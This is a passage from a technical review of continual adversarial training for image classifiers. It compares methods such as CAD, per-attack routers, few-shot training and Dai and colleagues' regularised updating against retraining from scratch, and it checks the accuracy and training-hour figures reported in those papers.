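The joint results also contain an inconsistency. For clean pictures and FGSM, the paper lists the joint model's FGSM accuracy as 47.65% in one order and 57.65% in the other, although joint training has no order. AIR reached 51.48% when FGSM came second, so it beat joint training there only if 47.65% is the correct figure.

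In the paper's one test where the allowed changes do differ, the model is trained on PGD at a large radius and then at a small one. Accuracy at the large radius ended at 10.9% with plain training, 29.1% with AIR and 36.6% with joint training. The paper prints the large radius as 8/255 and the small one as 80/255, which can't both be right.

### Ten attacked pictures per class

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) gave the defender much less data. At each stage after the first, its system (CAD) receives ten correctly labelled attacked pictures per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. In practice, these might come from users or a security team.

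CAD leaves the original classifier, called the target model, in place and adds a second network to handle attacked pictures. It works like this:

1. Train the second network fully on PGD examples, reserving space in its last layer for later attacks. Then freeze everything except that layer.
2. When a new attack arrives, discard the pictures that the network already classifies correctly. Treat the rest as new classes, so that an attacked cat is a different class from a cat under an earlier attack.
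3. Train the new part of the last layer for four epochs. To limit forgetting, also train on stored averages of the network's internal features, one for each class under each earlier attack.
4. For each incoming picture, a small third network decides how much weight to give the target model and how much the second network.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, numbered from 0, and cat is number 3. A cat image altered by the second new attack becomes class 23. The system divides 23 by ten, takes the remainder, 3, and outputs "cat".

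A 2025 revision of the paper tests CAD on two sequences of nine attacks each. On ImageNet-100, all nine attacks use gradients to search the ℓ∞ ball. The CIFAR-10 sequence starts with three ℓ∞ attacks, followed by two each for ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0, where ℓ0 limits the number of changed pixels.

The main reference, Premium-CAD, trains a separate defence model for each attack with plentiful data, and so is a set of specialists.

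| Sequence | Measure | CAD | Premium-CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, one norm | Mean accuracy on each attack at its own stage | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, four norms | Mean accuracy on all nine attacks after the last stage | 78.2% | 95.2% |

CAD nearly matches the specialists when every attack stays within the same norm ball, but it trails them by 17 points when the norm changes between attacks. Part of the difference may come from the datasets and the measures, since accuracy measured on each attack at the stage when it arrives doesn't show whether the model forgets that attack later.

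On CIFAR-10, too, part of the decline came with an attack whose norm was not new. Average accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the first ℓ2 attack and by 3.7 with the first ℓ1 attack. It rose slightly with the first ℓ0 attack, then fell by 4.6 points with the second ℓ0 attack.

Wang, Ling and colleagues also tested CAD on four unseen ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy on them was about 72% after training on PGD alone and 77% after adapting to four other ℓ∞ attacks. With simulated attacks, accuracy on the same unseen attacks levelled off at about 89% after 30 stages.

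They take the plateau as a sign that CAD could eventually resist unseen attacks without further updates. But the evidence covers only attacks that search the ℓ∞ ball in new ways, so it gives little indication of how CAD would handle StAdv or ReColor.

These accuracies are much higher than those of MAX or MSD because the attacker is weaker. The attacker knows the target model's architecture and training data but not the defence, and the test attacks are computed against the target model. In CAR, the attacker may use knowledge of the defence to design attacks.

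Wang, Ling and colleagues used a model without protection against forgetting as a lower baseline. By the last stage, its error on two of the earlier attacks exceeded 50%. Their main comparisons don't include a single model trained jointly on all nine attacks, so they don't show whether CAD's 17-point gap comes from using one model or from having so few pictures.

### A small router for each attack

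*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) describes a method intended to give some of the benefits of specialists without storing a whole network for each attack. The method freezes a large pretrained network and adds a shared set of small trainable modules, called experts. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that chooses and weights the experts.

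Another network, the sentinel, picks the router for each incoming picture. To train the sentinel without storing old pictures, the system keeps the mean and spread of the internal features for each earlier attack and draws artificial examples from them. The experts still change with each new attack, so the system limits forgetting by averaging the most active experts' new weights with their stored earlier weights.

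On ImageNet, the system faced seven attacks in turn. FGSM, PGD, two of their variants and Square Attack can all search for adversarial examples within the same ℓ∞ ball. BruSLeAttack differs most clearly in type because it alters only a few pixels.

After the sequence, accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 64.1% across the seven attacks and was 75.9% on clean pictures. The best competing method was *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024), which stores selected attacked pictures from earlier stages and trains on them again. Its accuracy ranged from 54.8% to 57.7% across the attacks and was 71.5% on clean pictures.

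These results probably overstate robustness to an attacker who targets the finished model. All seven methods in the comparison scored higher under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. This suggests the adversarial test images were generated against another model. The main comparison also includes neither a jointly trained model nor a separate model for each attack, so it doesn't measure how close the routers come to such specialists.

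### Few-shot continual adversarial training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, combined the small data budget of CAD with a different way of remembering earlier attacks. Their method has three parts:

- Before any new attacks arrive, training pushes clean pictures away from the boundaries between classes, which leaves room for attacked versions.
- For each past attack, the method describes the network's internal features with a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions. It then draws artificial features from the mixture for later training.
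- A balancing term keeps one past attack from dominating the updates.

The paper's supplementary materials report an ImageNet sequence of ten attacks, with ten pictures per class for each attack. The sequence includes FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which can all search the same ℓ∞ ball, and CW and DeepFool, which usually look for small ℓ2 changes.

| ImageNet, after ten attacks | Range over the ten attacks | Clean accuracy |
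|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 18.4% to 23.2% | 42.6% |
| *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* | 19.8% to 23.1% | 40.2% |
| *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* | 24.9% to 28.3% | 50.3% |

Much of the new method's robustness seems to come from the preparation before the first attack. In a shorter sequence of five attacks, reported in the supplement, average robust accuracy was 34.7% with about 10,000 pictures per stage. It was still 26.0% when each stage supplied only about 50 pictures, from ten random classes with zero to ten pictures each.

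In another comparison, the rival methods had the same preparation, and the new method led *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* by 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the attack. This lead is a better estimate of what the replayed features and the balancing term add.

One set of results in the supplement needs correcting. The supplement lists 55.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD at radius 16/255 and 27.7% at 8/255, but accuracy should not be higher at the larger radius, which allows every change the smaller one does. Swapping the two radius labels would not fully fix this, because accuracy is also higher after 50 attack steps than after 20 for every method at both radii.

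The supplement lists the new method's total computation as 1,231 petaflops, compared with between 1,232 and 1,335 for five rivals, so the reduction from the rival that used the least is negligible. None of the supplement's tables includes a model retrained on all the attacks with full data, so they do not show how much computation the method saves over retraining or how much accuracy it loses.

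## 2025 to 2026: retraining from scratch measured against updating the model

In 2025, Dai and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with updating the existing model, recording union accuracy and training hours after each new attack type.

### The experiment

The main sequence of attacks is ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor, and a second sequence is ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2. The model is a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette.

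For the from-scratch baselines, Dai and colleagues trained a new model for 100 epochs each time an attack type was added, using all the types known by then. They ran MAX, AVG and random sampling this way. They cite Maini and colleagues but did not run that group's method, MSD, which has no direct extension to StAdv or ReColor.

Updating starts with a specialist trained for 100 epochs on the first attack type. Each new type then adds 10 epochs of fine-tuning, or 25 in a longer version, at a hundredth of the initial learning rate. Dai and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the attacks for fine-tuning:

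- only the new attack type;
- MAX over all known types ("MAX updating" below);
- one known type per batch, drawn with Croce and Hein's rule, which favours the types with the highest error ("sampled updating").

They tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness with AutoAttack, and StAdv and ReColor robustness with 20 steps of each attack. They didn't check the StAdv and ReColor accuracies with a gradient-free attack, so these are less certain. This affects union accuracy on CIFAR-10 less, because the best models fail mostly under ℓ∞ attacks.

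### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues try to limit forgetting by adding a term to the training loss. The term comes from a theorem about logits, the scores a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities.

Let h(x) be the list of logits for picture x. Let d₁(x) be the furthest that attack 1 can move this list, measured as an ℓ2 distance, and d₂(x) the same for attack 2. If L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

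L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (average of d₁(x) + d₂(x) over n random pictures) + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

M₁ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the logits move, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The proof has three steps:

1. On each picture, the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two attacked lists of logits.
2. The direct distance between those lists is no longer than the detour through the clean logits, which is at most d₁(x) + d₂(x).
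3. The average over n random pictures is probably close to the true average, and the last term allows for the difference.

For example, suppose a network gives an image of a truck the logits 4 for "truck" and 1 for "cat". An ℓ2 attack can move them at most to (3, 2), a distance of 1.41, and StAdv can move them to (1, 3), a distance of 3.61. The usual loss is 0.31 after the ℓ2 attack and 2.13 after StAdv, so the gap is 1.82. For this loss M₁ is √2, and the bound is 1.41 × (1.41 + 3.61), or about 7.1. The bound holds, but it is almost four times the actual gap.

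The last term is small, at 1.4% of M₂ with 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence. It should be twice that, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂ and the proof uses only half that range.

A second version of the theorem replaces one attack with clean pictures and bounds the gap between the union loss and the clean loss by the same sum of distances. A network with low clean loss and small distances therefore has low union loss. Small distances alone aren't enough, since a network that gives every picture the same logits has no gap but can't classify anything.

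### The regulariser

The theorem suggests penalising the distances directly. The new training loss is

ordinary adversarial loss + λ · (average over pictures of the largest distance between attacked and clean logits)

Dai and colleagues call the added term adversarial ℓ2 regularisation. The ℓ2 refers to the distance between logits, and the attack can be of any type. Initial training uses the first attack type, and sampled updating uses the type drawn for the batch. To save time, the search for the largest distance uses a single attack step.

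The theorem does not guarantee that this regularisation helps against unknown attacks, because the bound contains a distance for each attack and initial training directly shrinks only the distance for the attack it uses. On CIFAR-10, the other distance seems to shrink too. A model trained only on ℓ2 attacks had 2.1% accuracy under StAdv, which warps images, while one trained on the same attacks with regularisation (λ = 1) had 48.2%. Regularisation lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%.

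Random noise can replace the search for the largest distance during initial training. In a test on twelve attack types, uniform noise raised an ℓ2 specialist's union accuracy from 0.1% to 6.2%, and the adversarial version with λ = 0.5 raised it to 5.9%, though both results are still very low. Noise is a poor choice for fine-tuning. Across 144 pairs of old and new attacks on Imagenette, it lowered union accuracy for many pairs, while the adversarial version raised it for most, by up to 8.7 points.

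### Forgetting

The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 model fine-tuned for 10 epochs on each new attack type alone. Each cell gives the result without the regulariser, then with it.

| Accuracy in %, after training on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Union over known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 / 69.8 | 2.1 / 48.2 | 28.4 / 34.0 | 69.7 / 69.8 |
| StAdv | 45.5 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.1 / 21.4 | 41.1 / 55.0 |
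| ℓ∞ | 70.5 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 47.3 | 41.6 / 42.1 | 8.0 / 36.7 |
| ReColor | 66.5 / 61.6 | 3.9 / 25.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 2.5 / 19.2 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowers ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points without the regulariser and by 8 points with it. A MAX model trained from scratch on both attack types has 58.7% accuracy against ℓ2, so about 11 of the 24 points seem to come from having to resist both attacks and the other 13 from forgetting.

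ℓ2 robustness returns when the model trains on ℓ∞, a similar attack. StAdv robustness does not, and after the ReColor update it is almost gone. The regulariser slows this loss but doesn't stop it. Training on the old attacks again works better: sampled updating with the regulariser ends the sequence at 34.9% union accuracy, compared with 19.2% for the regulariser and new attacks alone.

Wang and colleagues, in their work on fine-tuning against 21 attack types, explain forgetting by how far the weights move. Suppose a model fine-tunes on a new attack and its weights move a distance s. To a first approximation, the average loss over the old and new attacks changes by at most

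−g · s · cos ψ + ½ · λ_max · s²

g is the length of the average loss's gradient, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the new attack's gradient, and λ_max is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term lowers the average loss in proportion to the distance s, and the second raises it in proportion to s². The average loss cannot rise as long as s is below 2g · cos ψ / λ_max.

With g = 0.5, cos ψ = 0.6 and λ_max = 20, the safe distance is 0.03. Moving the weights by 0.015 lowers the average loss by at least 0.002, but moving them by 0.06 could raise it by 0.018. Training for many epochs on one attack moves the weights far in one direction, whereas switching attacks every batch keeps pulling them back. The formula holds only near the starting weights, so it can't be used to predict the effect of ten epochs of training.

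### The final comparison on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues' main comparison covers the models at the end of the sequence that starts with ℓ2. "Regularised updating" means sampled updating with the regulariser in both stages. The MAX updating row comes from their step-by-step results, and its hours are the sum across the steps.

| Accuracy in % | No attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Average | Union | Hours |
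|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, from scratch | 84.3 | 57.6 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| AVG, from scratch | 87.8 | 68.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 67.9 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| Random sampling, from scratch | 86.3 | 65.9 | 47.8 | 35.0 | 68.4 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Regularised updating | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| MAX updating | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 26.8 |

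Regularised updating has the highest average accuracy, more than four points above any model trained from scratch. MAX from scratch has the highest union accuracy because it does better against ℓ∞ attacks, which are the most effective attacks against every method here except AVG. MAX is the better choice for a defender who expects attackers to choose the best attack for each picture and who has enough time to train it.

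Adding the regulariser to sampled updating raises union accuracy from 29.4% to 34.9%. MAX updating has no regulariser, but its union accuracy is a point higher than that of regularised updating in the same total time. Regularised updating is four points more accurate on clean pictures and takes less time to update for each new attack. Its last update took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 for MAX updating.

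Longer fine-tuning nearly closes the gap to training from scratch with MAX. With 25 epochs per update, regularised updating reaches 36.8% union accuracy and MAX updating reaches 36.9%.

### Checking the hours

In that comparison, the hours for updating cover the whole sequence, but the hours for the other methods cover only the last of four training runs. A defender who retrains each time a new attack arrives also has to do the first three runs, whose hours Dai and colleagues list separately.

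| Hours on CIFAR-10 | MAX | AVG | Random sampling | Regularised updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| StAdv arrives | 23.7 | 23.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| ℓ∞ arrives | 79.0 | 33.1 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| ReColor arrives | 55.5 | 50.5 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Total | 167 | 116 | 43 | 21 |

Dai and colleagues write that retraining from scratch each time a new attack arrives takes 44 hours in total, while updating the model takes roughly 17. The 44-hour figure matches the time for random sampling, the fastest baseline. MAX, the only baseline with higher union accuracy than regularised updating, takes almost four times as long. The 17-hour figure falls between the times for sampled updating without the regulariser (15 hours) and with it (21 hours).

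Dai and colleagues' conference slides describe updating as "over 3x as fast" at each step, a figure that also fits random sampling. Regularised updating is 7 to 28 times as fast as MAX.

#### Hours that stop at the best epoch

The from-scratch hours are also lower than a defender would have spent. Dai and colleagues trained for 100 epochs but counted only the hours up to the epoch with the best accuracy on the known attacks, whereas they counted all the fine-tuning epochs for updating. They chose this rule to compare updating with the best possible early stopping, but a defender would have to train past the best epoch to identify it.

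The CIFAR-100 results give an idea of the size of the discount. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, and the network is the same, so an epoch should take about as long. MAX updating on four attack types did take about as long, at 8.5 hours on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100. But training from scratch on the four types, with either MAX or AVG, took 101 hours on CIFAR-100, about twice as long as on CIFAR-10.

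This is probably because the best CIFAR-10 models appeared around epoch 50, when the training schedule first cuts the learning rate. If so, running every epoch of every retraining with MAX would take about 233 hours, as it does on CIFAR-100, instead of 167. A defender could avoid much of that extra time by planning a shorter schedule from the start.

Early stopping also helps explain why MAX seems to take longer with three attack types (79 hours) than with four (56). The three-type run may have peaked late and the four-type run early. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same three types took only 69 hours on CIFAR-100. A slower computer or a mistake in the table could account for the rest.

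#### Entries that disagree

Several other entries conflict with each other:

- Initial regularised training on CIFAR-10 took 17.2 hours in the main results and 11.2 in the appendix. The total of 26.9 hours for regularised updating uses the larger number. By counting passes, the regulariser should raise the computation from 11 passes per batch to about 14, or 27%. The appendix shows a rise of 34% and the main results a rise of 98%, so 11.2 hours, and a total of 21, look more plausible.
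- The last MAX run on CIFAR-10 took 61.1 hours in one table and 55.5 in another, with identical accuracies.
- One CIFAR-10 model has 39.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 67.5% under ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy under attack can't be higher than clean accuracy, so the clean figure must be wrong.
- On CIFAR-100, random sampling has exactly the same results for ℓ∞ and StAdv as for ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor. The averages show that the second row is a copy of the first, so the three-type result is missing.

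None of these changes how the methods rank by training time. A tighter comparison would measure the hours in full runs on one kind of computer.

#### Whether the time saved matters

Retraining with MAX might be fast enough on pictures this small. Even 101 hours is a little over four days, so a company with seven days to recover could finish in time. But on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs would take 48 days on one A100 card, at the speed Jiang and Singh measured for MAX on three norms. More cards would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

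### How attack order and dataset change the ranking

The next table extends the comparison to both sequences and all three datasets. It shows the percentage union accuracy over the four attack types after the last one arrives, with the total hours for the sequence in brackets.

| Dataset, first attack type | MAX, from scratch | Random sampling, from scratch | MAX updating | Regularised updating |
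|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 37.4 (167) | 30.8 (43) | 36.0 (26) | 34.9 (21) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.4 (134) | 30.8 (45) | 41.5 (26) | 38.2 (21) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 18.7 (233) | 14.6 (81) | 14.6 (33) | 8.1 (32) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 19.2 (244) | 13.6 (–) | 18.6 (36) | 16.0 (34) |
| Imagenette, ℓ2 | 55.3 (32) | 45.7 (18) | 41.4 (4.3) | 42.6 (3.6) |
| Imagenette, ℓ∞ | 55.3 (36) | 45.7 (14) | 54.2 (4.8) | 52.0 (4.3) |

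Training from scratch with MAX gives the highest union accuracy in five of the six rows, and updating with MAX beats regularised updating in five of the six. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always beat the baselines, and they leave open whether retraining or updating is better in principle.

The order in which attacks arrive shouldn't affect training from scratch, because the final model trains on all four attack types at once. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, both sequences use the same final runs. CIFAR-100 has two separate sets of runs, and their union accuracies differ by 0.4 points for MAX, 0.5 for AVG and 1.0 for random sampling. Differences of about a point elsewhere in the table could therefore be due to chance.

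#### Starting with ℓ∞

Both kinds of updating do 3 to 13 points better when ℓ∞ comes first. On Imagenette, the regularised ℓ2 specialist has 25.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and three short rounds of regularised updating raise it only to 43.1%, compared with 56.9% for MAX trained from scratch. The regularised ℓ∞ specialist starts at 59.6% and, before any updating, has 52.9% union accuracy over all four attack types.

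A defender who already knows of several attack types can choose which one gets the long initial training, and these results favour ℓ∞. They are consistent with the earlier finding that ℓ2 specialists transfer better to unfamiliar attacks, because here the model later trains on the other types, and ℓ∞ is usually the hardest to add.

#### Updates that lower union accuracy

When the model trained on ℓ∞ attacks first, some of the updates made it worse. The table shows union accuracy after each stage of regularised updating, measured over all four attack types, including those the model has not trained on yet.

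| Union accuracy over all four types, % | ℓ∞ | then StAdv | then ReColor | then ℓ2 | MAX, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Imagenette | 52.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 55.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained only on ℓ∞ and StAdv had 44.0% union accuracy over all four attack types, the best result in any of the CIFAR-10 tables. The next two updates lowered that accuracy by almost six points. Accuracy against ReColor itself fell from 73.6% to 71.7% after the ReColor update.

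The sampling rule probably explains part of the decline. After the StAdv update, the CIFAR-10 model's test error was 54% under ℓ∞ attacks, 36% under StAdv, 26% under ReColor and 41% under ℓ2. If the training errors were similar, ℓ∞ attacks would get 60% of the batches when only ℓ∞ and StAdv are known, but 34% when all four are. Many batches would then go to attacks the model already resisted fairly well. MAX updating avoids this by using the most harmful attack for each picture. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly with each update, from 41.0% to 41.2% and then to 41.5%.

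Training from scratch on every known type can be wasteful for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, a MAX model trained only on ℓ∞ and StAdv reached 39.8% union accuracy over the four types in 24 hours, while one trained on all four reached 37.4% in 56 hours. Random sampling reached 37.6% with two types and 30.8% with four, in about 12 hours each. AVG did better with four types, reaching 30.4% compared with 26.8% for two. On Imagenette, the two-type and four-type MAX models both reached 55.3%.

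So retraining from scratch on all known attacks doesn't set an upper limit on union accuracy, or even produce the best from-scratch model. When a new attack type appears, a defender should first test the current model against it. Updating the model is worthwhile only if its union accuracy over the larger set of attacks is too low, and the old model is worth keeping until the new one proves better.

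#### CIFAR-100

Regularised updating does worst on CIFAR-100 when ℓ2 is the first attack, with 8.1% union accuracy compared with 18.7% for MAX. The regulariser lowers union accuracy here, since sampled updating without it reaches 10.6%.

Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks is harder on CIFAR-100. A more specific reason may be that updating started from a much weaker model there. Before any StAdv training, the regulariser raised the ℓ2 specialist's StAdv accuracy by 46 points on CIFAR-10 but by only two on CIFAR-100, from 4.2% to 6.2%. Dai and colleagues tested different values of λ on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but not on CIFAR-100, where another value might work better.

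More fine-tuning did not help either. With 25 epochs per update instead of 10, regularised updating fell from 8.1% to 7.4%, and sampled updating without the regulariser fell from 10.6% to 8.4%.

### Comparisons with more attack types

Later work extends parts of this comparison to more attack types but does not repeat it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ℓp specialists on 21 attack types for ten epochs, using several methods. On average over three datasets, AVG took 47,241 seconds (about 13 hours) and random sampling took 40 minutes. AVG therefore took about 20 times as long, close to the factor of 21 expected from the number of attacks.

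The extra time barely improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 51.5% for AVG and 51.4% for random sampling. The paper's own sampling method reached 51.8% in 40 minutes. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the attacks' gradients before each update, reached 52.1% but took as long as AVG. Going through the attacks in a fixed order was about as good as random sampling on CIFAR-10, at 51.2%, but almost three points worse on SVHN.

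These results support updating a model with one attack per batch when the list of attacks is long. But all the models start from a specialist, so the results don't show what training from scratch on 21 attack types would achieve. The scores are also weighted averages rather than union accuracies, and on CIFAR-10 each ℓp attack counts six times as much as any non-ℓp attack.

#### Joint training on colour attacks

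Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, trained models from scratch on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and five colour attacks together. Their method builds on the observation that ℓp attacks mostly change fine detail, while colour attacks shift large areas smoothly. A small classifier uses a picture's frequency spectrum to predict which group of attacks altered it. At several points in the network, the picture then passes through filters trained for that group.

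The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. ACE is one of the colour attacks, and MobileViT is a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer.

| Accuracy in % | ResNet-34: ℓ∞ | ResNet-34: ACE | MobileViT: ℓ∞ | MobileViT: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 26.0 | 61.6 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| Learned noise | 1.7 | 60.2 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| RAMP | 3.3 | 38.4 | 35.8 | 4.6 |
| TaFD | 34.4 | 69.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

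TaFD leads in all four columns, but the baselines vary suspiciously between the two networks. Learned noise has 1.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks with one network and 40.1% with the other, and RAMP shows a similar jump. A conflict between attack types should not depend so strongly on the network. More likely, some of the ResNet-34 baselines trained badly, so a defender shouldn't conclude from them that joint training fails on colour attacks.

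Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to fool the small classifier. It then misclassified almost every ℓ∞ picture, yet robust accuracy did not fall. Either the filters for different groups do similar things, or targeting the small classifier as well made the attack less effective against the model's final prediction. Xie and colleagues did not test updating, so it isn't clear whether a defender could add a new group of filters without retraining the whole model.

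Wang and colleagues tested their system of small routers on a sequence of norms: ℓ∞, then ℓ2, then ℓ1. They also fine-tuned the conventional methods on each new attack, training each new version to imitate the previous one. This test compares ways of updating a model and doesn't include retraining from scratch.

#### Pictures that were safe before the update

*Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* describes updates that improve a model's robustness overall but let attacks succeed on some inputs where they previously failed. Suppose a model resists attacks on 50 of 100 pictures. After an update, 8 of those 50 become vulnerable and 13 others become safe. Total accuracy under attack rises from 50% to 55%, but that figure doesn't show which pictures the update put at risk.

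The proposed remedy is to fine-tune with adversarial training while requiring the model to stay robust on the pictures where no attack succeeded before. A model retrained from scratch could also become vulnerable on some of these pictures, perhaps on more of them, because it doesn't inherit the old model's weights. Dai and colleagues report accuracy for whole test sets, so their results can't show whether updating or retraining exposes more pictures that used to be safe.
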